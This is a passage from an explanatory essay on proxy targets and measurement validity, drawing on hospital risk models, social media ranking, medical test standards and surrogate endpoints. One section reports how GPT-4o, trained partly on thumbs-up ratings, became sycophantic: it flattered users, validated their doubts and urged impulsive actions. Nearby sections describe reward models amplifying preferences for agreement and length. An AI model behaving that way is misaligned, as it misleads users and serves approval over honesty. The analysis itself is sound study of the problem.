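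Participants without a list started with highly relevant targets and gradually moved towards ones that the model predicted better. Those who saw relevance scores did the same but stopped sooner. Those with the performance list started with easily predicted targets and mostly stayed with them, though they looked for more relevant ones. Participants in all four versions rated their final choice as "moderately relevant", so they don't seem to have noticed the difference. One participant changed targets after seeing that other targets had higher sensitivity, and then thought of a reason they might be relevant.

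Guo and colleagues plausibly blame the drift on quick feedback about performance, but every version gave quick feedback, so the experiment can't show what people would have done with slower tools. The researchers also created a conflict between relevance and performance by choosing survey answers for which the more relevant targets were harder to predict. They reused the therapy data under new names to create the same conflict in the tutoring task. The results therefore show how people behave when this conflict exists, not how often it occurs. Experts who know the field may also be harder to sway than students.

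The participants' choices weren't necessarily mistakes, as the sepsis example shows. But the health-care figures suggest how ranking targets by how well models predict them could mislead a hospital. When the model was trained on avoidable cost, the 3 per cent of patients it ranked highest accounted for 21.5 per cent of that cost. The equivalent figures were 16.5 per cent for total cost and 14.8 per cent for chronic conditions. This ranking would put chronic conditions last, even though the figures differ partly because a few patients account for much of the spending.

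A relevance score might not have detected the problem either, because "health-care cost" and "health-care need" have similar wording. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their score compares wording and can miss causal relationships. Understanding why cost and need differ requires knowing that some patients get less care than others for the same illness.

### Predicting who would benefit

Even a perfect measure of need might be the wrong target, because the sickest patients are not always the ones the programme can help most. A comatose patient on a ventilator will be very expensive to treat but can't use a nurse's advice about medicines. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) tested another target on patients in Washington State who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The patients attended clinics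 run by Providence, the health system that was also starting to test the ECG model.

The clinics had been ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September 2024 one group of clinics switched to ranking them by predicted benefit. For a patient with characteristics x, this is

benefit(x) = E[visits | x, no programme] − E[visits | x, programme]

Nobody can observe both terms for the same patient, so no patient has a label for this target. The model has to estimate it by comparing similar patients who did and did not take part.

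Both groups of clinics chose from the 30 per cent of patients at highest risk and differed only in whom staff contacted first. The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by 20.4 per cent, about as much as two unrelated rankings would, or less. Patients with high predicted benefit tended to have newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses and more practical problems, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a medicine.

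After the switch, patients at the benefit-based clinics had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than the expected 187.5. Halving these visits just by changing the order of phone calls would be remarkable, and there are reasons for caution. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the researchers worked for Waymark, which ran the programme and earned its income from reducing these visits.

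The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Only about 31 per cent of the patients took part, and among them the estimated reduction was 208.4 visits. If the programme helped nobody else, the average reduction across all patients should be about

0.307 × 208.4 ≈ 64

and not 92. The uncertainty in both estimates is large enough to account for the gap, but the clinics may also have differed in some other way. A trial that randomly assigned patients to one ranking or the other would give a clearer answer. It could also measure their health directly, because fewer hospital visits could mean either that patients were better or that they had more trouble getting care.

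## Social media feeds and chat assistants: replacing one measure of approval with another

Researchers could check the hospital's cost target against blood tests and counts of chronic illness. Companies that run social media feeds and chat assistants say they want to give users what those users value, but no laboratory test measures that. The companies have records of approval instead, such as clicks, minutes watched and thumbs-up ratings. Several have trained a model on one of these records, decided it was the wrong one and switched to another.

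### YouTube's move from clicks to minutes to stars

YouTube's recommender predicts how each viewer will respond to a video and ranks videos accordingly. In 2011 its engineers set it to maximise clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that views surged, but that users often moved from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

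Cristos Goodrow, who ran the system, gives an example on YouTube's blog. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video that seems, from its title and thumbnail, to show the match. They find a person in a bedroom talking about it instead, and try another video. YouTube was measuring clicks, so it counted each of these disappointing videos as a success.

In 2012 YouTube switched to ranking videos by watch time, first in suggestions and then in search. It said that people who watch more are probably happier with what they find, and that more viewing would also bring its partners more revenue. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. YouTube accepted the drop, which suggests it believed in the new target, although longer viewing also let it sell more advertising.

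Watch time had faults too. Critics told Fortune (2019) that it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow writes that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. One of his engineers, Jim McFadden, told Arab News that after watching a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, he realised that the company's data did not record how much he had liked it.

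YouTube therefore began using satisfaction surveys in its recommendations in January 2017. In the system Goodrow describes, viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and tests it on survey answers withheld from training. This test can show whether the model predicts ratings well, but not whether a five-star video was worth the viewer's time.

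A viewer may also give five stars to a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and YouTube executives acknowledged to Arab News that the system would then recommend it more widely. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on the recommender, told Arab News that "users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth". In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend such "borderline" videos less often, so it was no longer ranking only by viewers' approval. Human evaluators judge videos by published guidelines, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. Americans' watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 per cent.

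At each step people noticed the fault and chose the replacement. The fault was easier to notice because the machine was good at its task. The recommender that maximised clicks filled YouTube with videos people abandoned, which made it hard to miss that people were clicking on videos they didn't like. A weaker recommender might have used clicks for years without much harm. Outsiders can't easily check whether each new target was better, because YouTube doesn't publish satisfaction data for individual videos.

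Other companies have done something similar. In January 2026 Meta described a model for Facebook Reels, its short videos, trained on answers to the question "How well does this video match your interests?" According to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Outlines How It’s Improved Its Reels Recommendations*, Meta had found that its earlier system achieved only a 48.3 per cent match with users' real interests, meaning the interests they reported in the survey.

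### Twitter's ranking and two alternatives

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter (now X) without the company's help. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. This second feed reflects the user's choice of whom to follow, so any difference between the two comes from the ranking. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

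The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | 0.47 higher |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | 0.75 higher |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | 0.24 higher |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | 0.17 lower |
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | 0.06 higher |
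| User wants tweets like this, political tweets | 0.18 lower |

Users only slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected, and they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in date order. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it, so the ranking was a success by the company's measure.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each person's answers about roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

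However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would see fewer tweets from Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many from Democrats insulting Republicans. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, so it could reinforce what readers already believed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this drawback, but that rule adds an aim the users had not stated.

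The simulation used only about 20 tweets per person, and about half of those had been chosen for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the sample had included more of them. The simulation also used people's actual answers, which a real platform would have to predict.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found that the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other side over periods of up to three months. That experiment couldn't measure whether rankings change what people post.

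Platforms can also make a feed less hostile without asking users about each post. In one experiment, a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly reduced users' exposure to toxic content while preserving their enjoyment of the platform (Northwestern University, 2026).

### Behaviour or considered judgement

Economists call what people choose their *revealed preferences* and what they say they want their *stated preferences*. They have usually trusted choices more, because a survey answer doesn't commit the respondent to anything and may be meant to please the researcher or make the respondent look good. If a man says he wants documentaries but watches football every night, he probably wants football. Survey results also depend on who responds, and Milli and colleagues concede that rating about 20 tweets in a row may have tired their participants.

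The case for asking people is that a feed records many things they do without deciding to. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that the ranking learns from these replies to show them more such posts, as if they had asked for them. The paper does not test this mechanism in an experiment.

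People are sometimes less open-minded on reflection than on impulse. Agan, Ludwig, Mullainathan and a colleague found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed users more from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preferences showed them less. Milli and colleagues found the opposite pattern for political groups. On reflection, some people apparently want to hear mostly from their own political side.

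Collecting more clicks and survey answers won't settle which of the two represents what people want. A better test might be to let users choose how much politics the next day's feed will contain, and see whether they keep the setting after a month. Their choice would affect what they see, and they wouldn't be making it in the middle of an argument.

Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can make users more likely to come back. This suggests that survey answers contain information about users' later behaviour that clicks don't. But companies profit when users return, and people return to habits they regret. The flat-earth videos are a problem whether a platform ranks by engagement or by survey answers, since a viewer may watch one to the end and sincerely recommend it.

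### The thumbs-up in GPT-4o's training

A chat assistant writes its answers, so its makers can train it to produce whatever earns approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong with GPT-4o, then the model used in ChatGPT. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

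OpenAI had reason to think the ratings would help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and training adds up the scores as

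reward = primary score + w × thumbs score

A candid answer gets a primary score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on the thumbs score, is 0.3, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. If w is 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.14 to 1.10. Training now rewards flattery, even though the primary scores haven't changed and the candid answer's is still higher.

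OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. The trial measured approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the company had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on 24 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

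The company has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of such doubts even when the metrics are good. In Meehl's comparisons, formulas did better than experts, but only at predicting an agreed outcome, and here the experts were questioning the outcome itself. One case can't show how often their hunches are right, and they may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

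It is also unclear how much the ratings were at fault, because the update changed memory and used fresher data too, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

### What people reward when they compare answers

Developers also collect *preference data*, in which people compare answers to the same question and choose the best. If people generally prefer flattery, models trained on these data would learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta paper co-written by Milli. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, because agreeing with a user who is right is appropriate.

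A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. Its judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched that of most human raters in 92 per cent of 299 examples. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
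| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak and often strongest when the user is right. But the datasets differ greatly on false claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. People's preferences therefore seem to depend on who they are, what they are judging and how the researchers put the question.

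Training can turn even a weak preference into a strong one. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time, excluding ties. A *reward model* learns from such data to score new answers. If it gives the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers a slightly higher score, a chat model trained only to get the highest score would choose that answer nearly every time. Developers add other signals and limits to prevent this, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

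Something similar has happened with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that training greatly amplified a slight tendency for the preferred answers to be longer. Length is a poor target, but it is sometimes a sign of a better answer. The paper also describes two attempts to remove this bias, both of which made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

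Reward models also make errors that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested one on several kinds of answers, including flattering, wordy and vague ones, and its preference conflicted with most people's in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even the best reward models have biases, including one towards the style of the language model they were built from.

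Sycophancy can come from information about the user as well as from training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

### Goodhart's law

These cases are examples of *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. Clicks correlated with satisfaction before YouTube maximised them, just as thumbs-up ratings correlate with good answers. Doctors face the same danger when they treat a *surrogate*, such as a laboratory value, instead of the illness. The relationship can break down in two ways, which call for different checks.

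One way a measure of approval can fail is through the selection of extreme scores. Suppose a site has 1,000 videos. For 990 of them, the click rate matches the value to viewers exactly, with 99 videos at each level from 1 to 10. The other ten have misleading thumbnails, a click rate of 12 and a value of 1. Across the whole site, the correlation between clicks and value is a high 0.93. If the site promotes the 100 most-clicked videos, their average value is 9.1, far above the site's average of about 5.5. If it promotes only the top ten, their average value is 1. The videos are the same in both cases, but clicks don't match value among the ten most-clicked.

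The other is a change in behaviour. Suppose four videos start with click rates that match their value perfectly, and the site announces that it will rank by clicks. The makers of the two worst videos respond with misleading thumbnails:

| Video | Value to viewers | Click rate before | Click rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2% | 8% |
| B | 4 | 4% | 10% |
| C | 6 | 6% | 6% |
| D | 8 | 8% | 8% |

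The correlation falls from 1 to −0.32, although the videos are no worse than before. YouTube saw creators respond in this way in 2012. Some made their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would necessarily work, because it was measuring how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

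Training a chat model combines the two. It favours the highest-scoring answers and changes the model, which then writes answers unlike any that people rated earlier. Even if no one is trying to cheat, ratings that were a fair guide to the old model's answers may be a poor guide to the new model's.

Engineers can look for failures of selection in data they already have by asking viewers about the ten top-ranked videos instead of a random ten. Old data can't reveal how creators will respond to a new ranking, so they have to introduce the ranking and ask viewers again. A small trial may still miss the problem, because few creators will change their thumbnails for a ranking that only one viewer in a hundred sees.

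## How a new measure can be shown better than the standard it is judged by

Asking viewers about the top-ranked videos helps only if their answers reflect what they value better than their clicks do, and that needs evidence. Doctors have had the same problem for much longer, because they regularly replace one test with another. They usually score the new test against the accepted one, so the new test counts as wrong wherever the two differ.

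Suppose 1,000 people take two tests for an illness that 200 of them have. The accepted test finds 160 of the 200 and also flags 40 healthy people. The new test makes no mistakes.

| | Accepted test positive | Accepted test negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 160, all ill | 40, all ill |
| New test negative | 40, all healthy | 760, all healthy |

The new test seems to miss 40 of 200 cases and raise 40 false alarms when it is scored against the accepted test. The accepted test gets a perfect score because it is being compared with itself. Testing more people would make these figures more precise, but they would still be misleading.

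For infections, *Clinically Adjudicated Reference Standards for Evaluation of Infectious Diseases Diagnostics* warns that comparing a new test with the standard one may measure agreement with an imperfect reference rather than correctness. In pathology, *Validation of digital microscopy* cites two studies by one team, in which diagnoses from slides viewed on a screen matched those made with a microscope in 95 per cent of digestive-tract cases and 87 per cent of urinary cases. Neither study established the true diagnoses, so these figures can't show whether the screen caused the mismatches.

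### Fair umpires

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, suggest looking at the consequences of each test instead of trying to measure its accuracy. Their first principle is to concentrate on the cases where the two tests disagree. The second is to settle those cases with a "fair umpire", a further test that may be imperfect but can tell ill people from healthy ones and favours neither test. The third is that the umpire can be something other than a laboratory test, such as how patients fare later, whether they respond to treatment, or whether they were exposed to a cause of the illness.

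In the example, researchers could follow everyone for a year and record a complication that affects 30 per cent of ill people. Five per cent of healthy people get the same symptoms for other reasons. These symptoms would be a very poor test for the illness, because they miss 70 per cent of cases. But they would appear in 12 of the 40 people whom only the new test flagged, compared with 2 of the 40 whom only the accepted test flagged.

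This works because the complication rate in any group is

b + p × (a − b)

where p is the share of the group who are ill, a is the rate among ill people and b is the rate among healthy people. If a and b are the same in both groups of disagreements, and a is larger than b, the group with the higher rate must contain a larger share of ill people. The umpire is unfair if a or b differs between the groups. For example, the new test might pick up milder cases, of whom only 5 per cent develop the complication. Then both groups would have two complications, and the new test would seem no better although it was right about all 80 people.

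Checking only the disagreements is enough to show which of the two is better, although discrepant analysis, which also rechecks only disagreements, inflated the model's score in the benchmark example. In that example, the answer key was right in 200 of the 270 disagreements and the model in 60. That difference of 140 equals the true difference between the key's 900 correct answers and the model's 760. Researchers need to check the agreements only if they also want to know how accurate either one is.

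The check used to settle disagreements between a new measure and the standard can easily lose its independence from them. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm*, researchers tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the software and the radiologist's report agreed, the researchers took that answer as true. When they disagreed, two readers reviewed the scan, but they could see both the report and the software's output. A reader who knows where the software found a clot may look harder at that spot, or may defer to the colleague who wrote the report.

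Panels of experts often serve as the reference standard when no adequate test exists. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* covers 318 studies that used a panel this way, and in 97 of them the panel was judging software, such as an AI model. A panel can consider more information than any single test provides. But if its members share the beliefs behind the accepted test, they will tend to agree with it. This is a particular problem when the software has found a sign that none of them knows.

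A new test can be shown to be better than the standard one by recording who later falls ill and checking which test predicted it better. This is useful for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the person ill and that nobody can observe directly. The NHS's *Prognostic value of interferon release assays and tuberculin skin test* summarises a British study that gave high-risk people two blood tests and the older skin test, then recorded who developed active tuberculosis. None of them was taking preventive treatment, which would have prevented some of the illness that the tests correctly predicted. The blood tests predicted illness better than the skin test did with a single low threshold. The skin test also did better with a stricter threshold for vaccinated people, so part of its weakness came from how doctors interpreted the results.

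A test that finds more cases may not help patients. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, consider a newer scan for blood clots in the lungs that detects milder disease than the old one. If the only treatment trials enrolled patients whom the old test had identified, doctors have to assume that treatment reduces the additional patients' risk by about the same proportion as in the trials, and that their risk is high enough to justify the harm treatment does. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a complication and seriously harms 2 per cent of the people who take it. Among 100 patients with a 30 per cent risk, it prevents 15 complications and harms two people. Among 100 with a 3 per cent risk, it prevents one or two complications and harms two people.

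*Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial design for testing this directly. Everyone takes both tests, and only people with conflicting results are randomised. In the example above, that is 80 people out of 1,000. A conventional trial would assign all 1,000 to one test or the other, but 920 of them would get the same treatment either way, so they would add random variation without helping to show which test is better.

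None of this has become routine. White, Langendam and colleagues (2026), in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that dealt with how to establish a new standard. From these they derived four steps:

1. Define what the standard is for, such as research or the care of patients.
2. Recognise how the current standard falls short.
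3. Compare the candidates to replace it.
4. Decide whether adopting one would improve patients' care.

Six of the 13 studies set up a standard for a particular condition, and five of those used a composite of several tests. A composite may be more accurate than any of its parts. However, if the new test is one of the parts, it will agree with the composite more often than its accuracy warrants. White and colleagues conclude that the field still needs formal guidance.

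### Umpires for the heart and the knee

The ECG study compared the network's score with the ejection fraction by checking both against what later happened to the patients. Patient Care Online reports that a reduced ejection fraction flagged 1.9 per cent of the Swedish sample and the model flagged 2.2 per cent, so neither had much advantage from picking only a few extreme cases.

Patients with only a high-risk ECG died suddenly more often than those with only a reduced ejection fraction, so the cases where the two measures disagree favour the ECG. But judging by death certificates slightly favours the network, because it was trained on the same kind of certificate. The American and Taiwanese records provide a more neutral test.

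Treatment could also bias this comparison, because every death that a defibrillator prevents makes a low ejection fraction look less dangerous than it is. The bias is probably small, since the Swedish patients with a low ejection fraction died suddenly almost as often as patients in the defibrillator trials who did not receive a device.

The philosopher Eran Tal describes a general form of this problem in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023). *Target specification bias* arises when the recorded target differs from the one decision-makers have in mind, often because they want to know what would happen in a situation that the records don't describe. For example, a cardiologist wants to know a patient's risk without a defibrillator, but the records show what happened to patients after they received whatever treatment their doctors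 chose.

Suppose 100 similar patients each have a 10 per cent risk of sudden death without a device. Doctors give devices to 50 of them, which halves the risk for those 50. The recorded rate is then

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.5%

A model that predicts 7.5 per cent will look perfectly accurate, while one that correctly predicts what the cardiologist wants to know will seem to overestimate. Tal argues that this bias makes models look more accurate than they are for the decision at hand, even when the data are complete and representative.

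He recommends borrowing from metrology, the science of measurement. The official second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no real clock contains. Physicists estimate how much heat, magnetic fields and other disturbances shift the clock's rate, correct for them and state the remaining uncertainty. A hospital could similarly estimate how many deaths its treatments prevented, but the accuracy of that estimate would depend on how well trials had measured the treatments' effects in similar patients.

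For the knee X-rays, there is not yet a fair way to compare the radiologist's grade with the network's score. The network was trained on both the patient's pain and the grade, so neither is a neutral test. How much pain a joint replacement relieves would be a much fairer test, since nobody designed either measure to predict it.

### How thermometers came to correct the sense of touch

People sometimes have to improve a measure without an independent standard to check it against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they did this for temperature. The first instruments, called thermoscopes, contained a fluid that expanded when warmed, but they had no numerical scale. People had reason to trust them because the fluid generally rose when things felt hotter.

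People first judged the thermoscope by their own sense of hot and cold. Once they trusted it, they could use it to correct that sense. If someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading. It is more reasonable to conclude that the sensations are misleading than that the water has two temperatures, particularly as the thermoscope and the hands agree most of the time. Chang uses the term *epistemic iteration* for this process, in which people build a new standard on an imperfect old one, then use the new standard to correct the old.

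Dividing a mercury thermometer's tube into equal degrees assumes that mercury expands evenly with temperature, but checking this seems to require a thermometer that is already correct. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault instead checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass could differ by several degrees at high temperatures, even though they matched at the freezing and boiling points of water. Air thermometers were more consistent, so he preferred them. This test can rule out a type of thermometer but can't prove it accurate, because all thermometers of that type may share an error.

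Agreement with the old standard is therefore useful, even though it can't show that the new measure is better. In the example with 1,000 people, the two tests agree on 920, which is a good reason to think they detect the same illness. Likewise, the morphed heartbeats showed known signs of heart disease, which made the unfamiliar slur more credible. If the morphed heartbeats had contradicted everything cardiologists knew, a fault in the network would have been the more likely explanation.

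The comparison with thermometers makes some of the other cases look stronger than they are. Temperature eventually became part of a physical theory that connects it with pressure, work and many other quantities, so physicists could check it in many ways. We have no comparable theory of pain, and even less theory about whether somebody enjoyed a video. Chang doesn't claim that iteration must lead to the truth, and without connections to other quantities, successive measures may become more consistent without getting closer to what they are meant to measure.

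### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

A measure can predict an outcome well and still mislead people who try to improve the outcome by changing the measure. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its doctors first gave the drugs to each patient and randomised only patients whose extra beats had been suppressible. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

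| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

There was about one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs. Extra beats did still predict death, and a fair umpire would have confirmed this. The mistake was to treat them as a *surrogate*, assuming that a drug that stopped the extra beats would also remove the risk of death.

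The statistician Ross Prentice had set out in 1989 what a surrogate would need in order to replace the true outcome in a trial. It must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on it. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the outcome, this second condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For a surrogate to be valid, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient had must tell them nothing more about the outcome. The drugs tested in CAST badly violated this condition. A patient whose heartbeat was regular because of flecainide was in more danger than the regular heartbeat suggested, since the drug could itself cause fatal arrhythmias.

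Prentice's criterion is demanding. To check it, researchers need trials that recorded the true outcome as well as the surrogate, which requires the wait that the surrogate was meant to avoid. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug may not meet it for the next, because the next drug may have a different side effect.

In the CAST pattern, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen because the treatment has a harmful side effect. It can also happen when a third factor, such as general fitness, improves both the surrogate and the outcome, so that changing the surrogate does nothing for the patient.

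The paradox can arise even without either of these. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in 70 patients whose survival doesn't depend on it, and raises it in 30 patients for whom high pressure is dangerous. Average blood pressure may well fall, and lower pressure improves survival on average, but more patients die. Ruling this out requires assuming that the drug doesn't worsen the surrogate in the patients whose survival depends on it most.

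One response is to use several early outcomes together. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine them into a forecast of the long-term outcome:

index = E[long-term outcome | early outcomes, characteristics]

Researchers fit this forecast on older data that include the long-term outcome, then compare the average forecast for the treated and untreated groups in a new experiment. For a job-training programme in California, a forecast based on employment over the first six quarters gave a good estimate of the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

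The key assumption is that the treatment affects late outcomes only through the early outcomes, which is Prentice's condition applied to a group of measures. This is easier to believe for a group than for one measure, because a group can cover several routes from treatment to outcome. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in both sets of data. It may not be if, for example, people have begun to work towards the early outcomes in the meantime, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Any supervised learning method can fit the index, but a more accurate forecast doesn't make either assumption more likely to hold.

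These conditions matter less for a measure that doctors use only to choose patients, such as the slur in an ECG. No one is proposing a drug to remove the slur, but if someone developed one, a normal-looking trace afterwards would be poor evidence that the patient was safe.

### Patients whose outcome nobody can know

Every method so far needs a true outcome at some point, and some cases don't have one. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients whom doctors had resuscitated after cardiac arrest, many in a coma. Doctors withdrew life support from 1,650 of them, usually because they saw little chance of recovery. Those patients died, so nobody can know whether they would have woken up.

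Schoeffer and colleagues call this *label indeterminacy*. It goes further than the selective labels of the bail cases because researchers have several ways to fill in the missing labels and no principled way to choose between them. The team trained ten models that differed only in how they handled these patients. Some used estimates from a panel of 38 experts, who reviewed patients' records and judged how likely each patient would have been to recover with continued treatment.

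Doctors often use a 1 per cent chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing life support. The table shows five of the models, their accuracy on patients whose outcome was known, and the share of the other patients they put at or below that threshold.

| How the model treats patients whose life support was withdrawn | AUC, known outcomes | Given at most a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
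| Assumes that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copies the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Uses all three experts' estimates for each patient | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Uses the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The AUCs are practically identical, so testing on known outcomes gives no reason to prefer any model. Yet for 323 patients, 19.6 per cent of those whose life support was withdrawn, at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of 1 per cent or less while another predicted more than 10 per cent. Rescaling the predictions wouldn't remove the conflict, because the models also ranked patients differently. For 74 patients, one model's prediction was in the bottom third and another's was in the top third.

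Part of the spread comes from how the researchers converted the experts' answers into numbers. They used the top of each range, so "very small chance", meaning 1 to 5 per cent, became 5 per cent. If two experts saw no chance and the third chose that answer, the average would be 1.7 per cent, already over the threshold. Using the middle of each range would probably have brought the expert-based models somewhat closer to the others, but it would not have shown who was right.

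Agreement among experts isn't a fair test, because the experts may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawals. Hospitals that rarely withdraw life support could provide outcomes for similar patients in future, but their care and their patients may differ, and those outcomes wouldn't show what would have happened to the 1,650 patients. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that designers look for something else to predict that has a knowable answer and still helps doctors decide.

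### Whether findings can be independent of theory

People must interpret even a knowable answer, and some philosophers think this limits what machine learning can discover. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion argues that it does not, against two of these philosophers, Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge.

Ratti distinguishes three levels of novelty in molecular biology. A finding at the lowest level adds a new model to a familiar family of models. A finding at the next level shows that the family needs modifying, and one at the highest level changes the concepts biologists use to describe what they study. He argues that machine learning achieves only the lowest level. Biologists label the data with existing concepts and use existing theory to decide whether to believe a program's unexpected results. Boge worries that a network can predict well without anyone knowing what it has detected. People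 need background knowledge to gain understanding from its success, and that knowledge is scarcest in the unexplored areas where a discovery would be most radical.

Champion replies that a label can identify something without explaining it, so using an old label doesn't rule out a new explanation. In 2018 researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. Scientists agreed on where aftershocks had happened but disputed what triggers them. The network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for existing theoretical models, and its predictions led the researchers to three physical quantities that account for nearly all the variation in those predictions.

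This example clearly shows that the existing theory could be improved, but finding that out didn't require deep learning. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, matched the network's AUC with a model that had only two adjustable numbers.

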